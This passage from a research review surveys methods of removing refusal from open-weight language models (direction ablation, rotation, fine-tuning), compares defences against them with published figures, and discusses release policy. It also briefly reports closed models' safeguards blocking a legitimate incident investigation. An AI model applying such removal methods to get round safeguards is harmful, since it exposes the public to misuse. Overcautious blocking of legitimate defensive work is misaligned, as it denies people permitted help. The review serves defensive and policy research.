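A more direct approach is to simulate the removal of refusal during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) does this by ablating the difference-in-means direction. According to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation in Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes a similar method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). In Gemma 3 1B, ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49%. It also raised the rate of needless refusals of Alpaca instructions from 0% to 11%, which is a large drawback for a defence that still fails about half the time.

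Other defences are designed to hide the direction. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins and corrects the later weights so that the model should behave as before. After ablation, refusal scores were 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it in Llama 3 8B, and 14.70 points higher in Gemma 2 9B. The defence also reduced Gemma's usefulness more than Llama's.

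Brugere and colleagues train the model so that the direction can hardly be found at all. Their method, INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference between their averages. It measures the separation as

(a − b)² / (v + w)

where a and b are the average coordinates of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v and w are the variances. If the averages are 3 and −3 and both variances are 1, the separation is 36/2 = 18. If training moves the averages to 0.5 and −0.5, it falls to 0.5. The training also rewards the model for keeping its original refusals and its answers to harmless requests. Refusal must then depend on some other difference between the requests, which deleting the estimated direction doesn't remove.

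Brugere and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of these defences so far, applying seven of them to eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They tested the defences against ordinary ablation, the affine correction of Marshall and colleagues, removal of several directions, an automated search for the best ablation, and beginning the model's answer for it. Besides harm, they measured coherence, needless refusals, MMLU accuracy and directness (the share of answers that address the question).

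The overall score is the average safety across the five attacks, multiplied by the worst of the three measures of behaviour and by the share of MMLU accuracy that the model keeps. The first three columns of figures below are for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the last is the average across models. "Highest harm" is the result of the most effective attack.

| Defence | Harm after ablation | Highest harm | Directness | Overall score, all models |
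|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

The last three are general safety defences that were not designed to resist ablation. Refusal aliases had the lowest harm on this model, but only 53% of the answers addressed the question and 54% were coherent text. Harm was low because the defence had largely broken the model.

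ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it hardly reduced harm after ordinary ablation, although its training targets that edit. Attacks that began the answer for the model succeeded more often with ReFAT than without it (harm scores of 0.53 and 0.10), so the training may have weakened ordinary refusal. These results conflict with the earlier one for Llama 3 8B, which wasn't among the eight models. Brugere and colleagues retrained every defence with its published default settings, which may suit some models badly.

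Qwen 2.5 7B trained with representation rerouting scores nearly the same as the undefended model on most measures, which suggests that the training barely changed it. When Brugere and colleagues searched for better settings, the method's overall score on this model rose from 0.46 to 0.76. The main ranking therefore probably underrates some of INSEP's competitors, although INSEP was still ahead after the search.

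INSEP's result is the most encouraging for defenders. Ablation hardly worked, and the model kept its accuracy and gave direct answers. However, INSEP's inventors ran the comparison themselves, and most of the attacks estimated the direction from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data. They report that the defence also held when the prompts came from a separate collection. They didn't test an attack that trains a new direction on the defended model, and they describe INSEP as making removal harder but not impossible.

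### Defences against fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant safeguards address another threat, fine-tuning on harmful examples. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates such fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. SEAM links harmful learning to ordinary learning, so that training on harmful answers should ruin the model's other abilities. Neither method trains against ablation, and Kuo and colleagues tested whether ablation bypasses these safeguards.

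The next table shows the percentage of requests to which Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer before and after ablation, according to HarmBench's classifier.

| Test set | No extra defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave little protection. TAR gave more, but it lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4 before any attack, while SEAM lowered it only to 63.0. Part of TAR's resistance may come from the model being less capable, and few developers would accept such a large loss.

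The rates after ablation also count more attempts than the rates before it. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as a success if any version produced a harmful answer, while the rates before ablation allow one attempt. A single version chosen using separate requests still produced harmful answers to 84% of AdvBench requests with SEAM, but to only 30% with TAR. The paper gives TAR's HarmBench rate across all versions as 33% in one place and 77% in another, so TAR's apparent resistance on that test set may be an error.

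In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, Kuo and colleagues compared ablation with fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests, and TAR lowered this by about 26 percentage points. ART alone lowered the success of ablation by 34 points but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining the two left success rates of 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for ablation. In the table above, ablation succeeded much less often against TAR alone, at 26%. Both experiments used BeaverTails, so the result evidently depends a lot on the details of the training. Still, each method mainly resisted the attack simulated in its training.

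### Written reasoning as a second barrier

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may itself support a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. They gave the model 100 harmful instructions that it had refused when unmodified, and steered it away from refusal under different conditions.

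| Reasoning | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, held fixed | No | 0% |
| Original, held fixed | Yes | 39% |
| Suppressed | Yes | 70% |
| Rewritten under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Rewritten under steering | No | 48% |

When the model had to answer after its original reasoning, steering along the usual direction made it comply in only 39% of cases. Steering along a direction taken from the end of the reasoning had a similar effect, at 43%. Suppressing the text of the original reasoning raised compliance to 70%, so that text seems to have restored some of the refusal that steering removed. Yang and colleagues conclude that both the activations and the written reasoning carry refusal.

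The comparison between 39% and 70% lacks a control, because Yang and colleagues don't report how often the model complies when they suppress its reasoning without steering. Suppression alone may have caused some of the extra compliance, in which case the reasoning matters for refusal but doesn't specifically counteract steering.

The reasoning gives little protection to a downloaded model. When the steered model wrote new reasoning, compliance rose to 94%. Holding the original text fixed helps separate the two influences, but someone who controls the model has no reason to do it. The rewritten reasoning produced 48% compliance even after the steering stopped, so an early edit can keep affecting the answer through the text. A hosted service could perhaps check the reasoning before showing an answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a service could also watch for a refusal signal in the activations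 and suppress the reasoning when it appears.

These results come from one model, and the study doesn't test whether GPT-OSS-20B, the other reasoning model discussed earlier, resisted deletion of a single direction for the same reason. The judge was also imperfect. It matched the human labels on 86% of 50 answers, compared with 68% for phrase matching.

### Edits that the defences haven't faced

The table below shows which kinds of removal Labunets, Kuo and colleagues, and Brugere and colleagues tried against each defence.

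| Defence | One estimated direction | Several directions | Fine-tuning | Rotation or trained edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied openings | Yes | No | No | No |
| INSEP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ReFAT | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Refusal aliases | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ART | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Booster | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TAR | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SEAM | Yes | No | Yes | No |

None of these studies tested a rotation, so we can only infer whether the defences would resist one. Angular Steering and Selective Steering depend on an estimated refusal direction, so a defence that spoils the estimate should also make them less effective. A defence that leaves the direction in place but trains the model to refuse without it may do worse against rotation, because a rotation can push activations past zero to the harmless side, which ablation can't do.

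Trained edits are probably a greater threat to methods such as INSEP. StiefelSteer doesn't need to estimate the refusal direction to find its subspace, because its training rewards the model's answers. A defended model that refuses only harmful requests must still represent them differently from harmless ones somewhere, and training might find that difference. Fine-tuning can change the weights even more freely.

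A fair test would therefore train the removal method on the defended model, with as much effort as the defender put into the defence. A defence would still be useful if removal were possible but expensive, or if removal destroyed most of the model's abilities.

### Leaving out the knowledge

All these defences leave the model's harmful knowledge in place and try to stop people from reaching it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open weights will require removing that knowledge instead of relying on refusal. One way is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. If a model never learned how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, removing its refusal could not reveal the method, whether the edit was a deletion, a rotation or a nonlinear map.

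This would make the geometry of refusal much less important, but only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A model can write a fraudulent email or hateful text without knowing any rare facts, and the facts behind many dangerous tasks also appear in ordinary science. Someone who found the missing material could also supply it in a prompt or through fine-tuning, though filtering might still help by making them look for it elsewhere.

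Neither Kuo and colleagues nor Brugere and colleagues tested a model trained on filtered data, because both groups added their defences to models that had already been trained. A direct comparison would need two models trained the same way, one with the dangerous material and one without it. Researchers would then remove refusal from both and measure how well each performs the dangerous task, since a filtered model may comply but answer incorrectly.

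## What does this imply for releasing model weights?

Geometry-aware removal adds little to the risk of releasing weights today, because ablation and fine-tuning already remove refusal from most open-weight models with little loss of ability. It would add more if developers started releasing models that resisted those simpler methods.

The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm that something makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose an attacker could score A out of 100 on some dangerous task with an ablated model, F with a fine-tuned one and R with a rotated one. For an attacker who can use all three methods, the invention of rotation adds

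max(A, F, R) − max(A, F)

If A is 70, F is 75 and R is 74, rotation adds nothing for someone who can fine-tune the model, even though it beats ablation. For someone who can't fine-tune, it adds 74 − 70 = 4. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, therefore lists the substitutes available to each kind of actor among the evidence that a release committee needs.

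### What better geometry could add

Rotation might leave an attacker with a more capable model than ablation does. In Dang and Ngo's tests, the difference was about two percentage points and appeared mainly in small models, which are the least able to help with anything dangerous.

Fine-tuning is a harder method to improve on anyway. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that further training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% in gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open-weight models. The model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a difficult science exam. Rotation could still preserve some dangerous ability that other methods damage, but the comparisons so far measured general abilities such as school mathematics and would probably not show this.

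Success on models that resist ablation would matter more, but nobody has clearly demonstrated it. StiefelSteer succeeded on a safety-trained Qwen model, but the comparison didn't include ablation, so we can't tell whether that model resists it. The smaller gpt-oss model is a better candidate, since three ablations failed to remove its refusals cleanly. But ordinary further training removed refusals from the larger gpt-oss model, so a model can evidently resist ablation and still be vulnerable to an attacker who uses other methods.

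Some apparent resistance to ablation also disappears outside the rotation papers, whose ablation baselines did poorly on Llama 3.1 8B. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, tested the same model and an ablated version on requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the original scored 97 out of 100 for refusing consistently and the ablated version about 3. The nonprofit's benchmark differs from the rotation papers', and whoever made the ablated version may have used a better direction, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing this model's refusal requires a rotation.

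Removing refusal takes much less skill than it used to because software now automates ordinary ablation, not because of better geometric methods. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that the job used to require a senior data scientist and now takes a laptop costing about $400. Rotation is unlikely to make the job easier because, unlike ablation, it requires someone to choose a plane and an angle.

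Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of making it. WXXI News reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed about 600 ablated models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026. Tech Against Terrorism later counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or free of safeguards, but this category is broader, and several repositories can hold versions of the same model. These counts measure supply, so we can't tell from them how many people use the models or for what.

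### Edits that travel with the file

How far an altered model spreads depends partly on whether the alteration is in the weights or in the software that runs them. Fine-tuned and permanently ablated models can be shared as ordinary files, so one skilled person can do the work for everyone else. The rotations of Vu and Nguyen and of Dang and Ngo act while the model runs, so anyone sharing a model altered this way also has to share the altered software, and the recipient has to get it working.

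Run-time edits need extra software, which makes them less useful to the unskilled users for whom refusal is still an obstacle. Most people who can manage that software can also fine-tune a model, so they gain the least from another method. Run-time edits could become more useful to unskilled users if common software adds support for them, or if one operator runs an altered model as a service for many customers.

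Run-time edits are also harder to detect. A site that hosts models can find and label altered weights, but a run-time edit leaves the published file unchanged, so counts of ablated models don't include it.

### Testing the model that an attacker could build

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can change. They tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss themselves before OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

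OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested whether an attacker could bring a gpt-oss model to "High" capability, a threshold in its safety framework. In biology, reaching that threshold means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The company first removed refusal, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

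A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of its ability, as one test shows. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored about 0 because it always refused, while human experts scored about 20%. After the training, the model scored higher than the experts, but it remained below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The biology version scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In outside tests by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model at the time. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the results contributed to the decision to release it.

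The claim that the release barely advanced open models has one exception. On a test of troubleshooting unpublished laboratory protocols, gpt-oss outperformed three other open models by a statistically significant margin, both before and after the extra training. But Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models this training, so they probably overestimated the altered model's lead. They may also have underestimated its ability, because their training sets were small and the software around the model was simple. The outside tests are valuable because OpenAI had a commercial interest in the answer.

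As a baseline for gpt-oss in biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent what an attacker might get from a closed model through jailbreaks. But a hosted model's operator can also detect misuse and close accounts. If those measures work even partly, o3 is less useful to an attacker than its score suggests, and the open release adds more risk than the comparison suggests.

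Small increases can also add up to a large one. If each new open model is 3% more capable than the best one before it, ten releases add 34%, although each looks minor next to its predecessor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this, and Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk for the same reason. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives, so even marginal risk often goes unmeasured.

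### What government testers find

Government institutes now evaluate open-weight models themselves. In July 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests covered only misuse through prompts, and people can also remove refusal from the weights. CAISI did not test any version with refusal removed.

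CAISI and OpenAI both accept that refusal can be removed from open-weight models. CAISI measured the refusals that ordinary users meet and added a warning, while OpenAI removed refusals and measured what the model could do without them. OpenAI's approach is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it costs more and produces a dangerous model that the tester has to keep secure.

Refusal was already a weak barrier to some offensive cyber work. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits for software flaws without an openly malicious purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and that refusal training is "often easily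 reversible" for anyone with the weights.

The same was true of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a joint UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on simulated networks. If an unmodified model already cooperates, removing refusal by any method adds nothing. In Wallace and colleagues' cybersecurity tests, gpt-oss never refused, and removing refusal gave it no advantage. Removal matters more for obviously harmful requests and for sensitive biology questions, some of which GLM-5.2 refused, though it refused fewer than the American models did.

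These results are also a reason to rely less on OpenAI's reassuring conclusion from 2025. No model in that study completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. A year later, UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The two studies used different networks, and the later one had no active defenders. Even so, a test of an open model from 2025 is weak evidence of how dangerous a 2026 model would be without its refusals.

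### How long closed models stay ahead

The most capable models are still closed. An attacker who wants the same ability without an operator's controls has to wait for an open model to catch up. AISI regards this delay as time for defenders to prepare.

Recent estimates put open models four to seven months behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index. On cybersecurity, AISI found a gap of four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated network attacks, compared with six to ten months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber gap at six to seven months.

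Epoch and AISI use different tests, so these figures don't establish that the cyber gap has widened again. AISI also warns that its estimate doesn't predict when open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The gap can be much smaller in other fields. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

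A model's price can matter as much as its ability. AISI estimates that, at list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

A US executive order of June 2, 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for measuring their cyber abilities, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The resulting framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Those are the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. Starting with the most capable models, which are closed, makes some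 sense, but only if open models remain much less capable.

Government testing of a model doesn't amount to permission to release it. The two institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, a few days before the planned release of its weights. The news site TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released them. It is also unclear who is accountable if someone modifies an open model and then causes harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

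*Guardrails Under Test*, which presents Tech Against Terrorism's research, proposes testing whether a model resists ablation before its weights are released. This is sensible, but a test limited to deleting one direction could give false reassurance, since fine-tuning can still remove refusal from a model that passes. A developer who claims that refusal resists removal should therefore test the model against the deletion of several directions, rotations, trained edits and fine-tuning. Geometry matters most to release decisions when a developer makes this claim. A developer who assumes that attackers will remove refusal can skip these tests and test what the model can do without it.

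Developers also have options between unrestricted release and complete withholding. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists hosted access, early access for selected users, weights with safeguards, and no release of weights. It assumes that sophisticated attackers can remove the built-in safeguards and treats those safeguards as useful mainly against less capable attackers. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the closed frontier, with the most intensive testing and an outside audit for any model that exceeds it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tying release to concrete, testable safety criteria and for withholding a model that can't meet them.

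Built-in refusal still has some value under these proposals. A person acting on impulse may give up after a refusal, even if they could easily download a replacement model. That value shrinks as ready-made ablated models become easier to find, even without any advance in understanding refusal geometry. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends a new review when people are seen removing safeguards or when running a model becomes much cheaper. Such a review can affect only later releases, because released weights can't be recalled.

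### Does needing access limit misuse?

In their ethics statement, Dang and Ngo acknowledge that steering methods have beneficial and harmful uses. They argue that their method needs access to a model's internals and can't work through an ordinary hosted interface, "limiting potential misuse vectors". This is true of hosted models, so the method doesn't work against the most capable systems.

The need for access to a model's internals offers little reassurance about the eight models tested, because all were open-weight and anyone who downloaded them had that access. The requirement does mean attackers can alter only models whose internals they can reach, but open models are only months behind closed ones, so it delays attackers more than it excludes them.

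According to the same statement, the evaluations measure refusal "rather than generating actual harmful content". That isn't right, because the main results include the share of answers that classifiers rated harmful, and the edited models had to write those answers first. The requests did come from public test sets, which limits the danger of the experiments.

There is still little evidence that terrorists use models without refusals. Tech Against Terrorism found no sign of such use apart from one extremist chatbot, and its benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asked for but doesn't test whether that person could act on it. These are good reasons not to treat the number of ablated models as a measure of harm. But people can run these models privately, where developers can't observe them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

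### Openness, publication and defence

Open weights have benefits even if refusal is easy to remove. AISI notes that people can run open models without sending data to a company, adapt them to particular tasks and keep using them after a provider would have withdrawn them. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires the weights. Outside researchers could not have run most of the experiments on refusal geometry without them.

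Defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the safeguards of closed Claude models misclassified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights. The companies argued that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that openness helps people find and fix vulnerabilities.

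Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a seller of closed models, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Several of the signatories have commercial interests on the other side. The more substantial disagreement is about speed. Clem Delangue, who leads Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Another interviewee, Papadatos, replied that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. Both can be right, because a shared defence helps only organisations that can install it.

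Publishing removal methods raises a similar problem. When researchers disclose a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can usually send users a fix. A model developer can fix the next version, but attackers can keep the old one. Warning the developer early therefore gives less protection than it would for other software, and publication mainly benefits future models. For example, published removal methods allowed Brugere and colleagues to show that several defences were weak.

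Researchers also differ in how much they release. Vu and Nguyen published code, as did Dang and Ngo. Wallace and colleagues kept their altered models private and described their training only in general terms. They judged that the value of being transparent about the process outweighed the little help it gave attackers. A developer can thus report how much a removal method achieves without distributing the means to repeat it, although the result is then harder for outsiders to check.

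Withholding the code for the rotations published so far would probably have prevented little harm, because ablation was already public and easier to share. There would be a stronger case for withholding a method that defeated a defence that a released model relied on. If the model also had dangerous abilities that no other open model had, publishing the full method could do harm that neither the researchers nor the developer could reverse.
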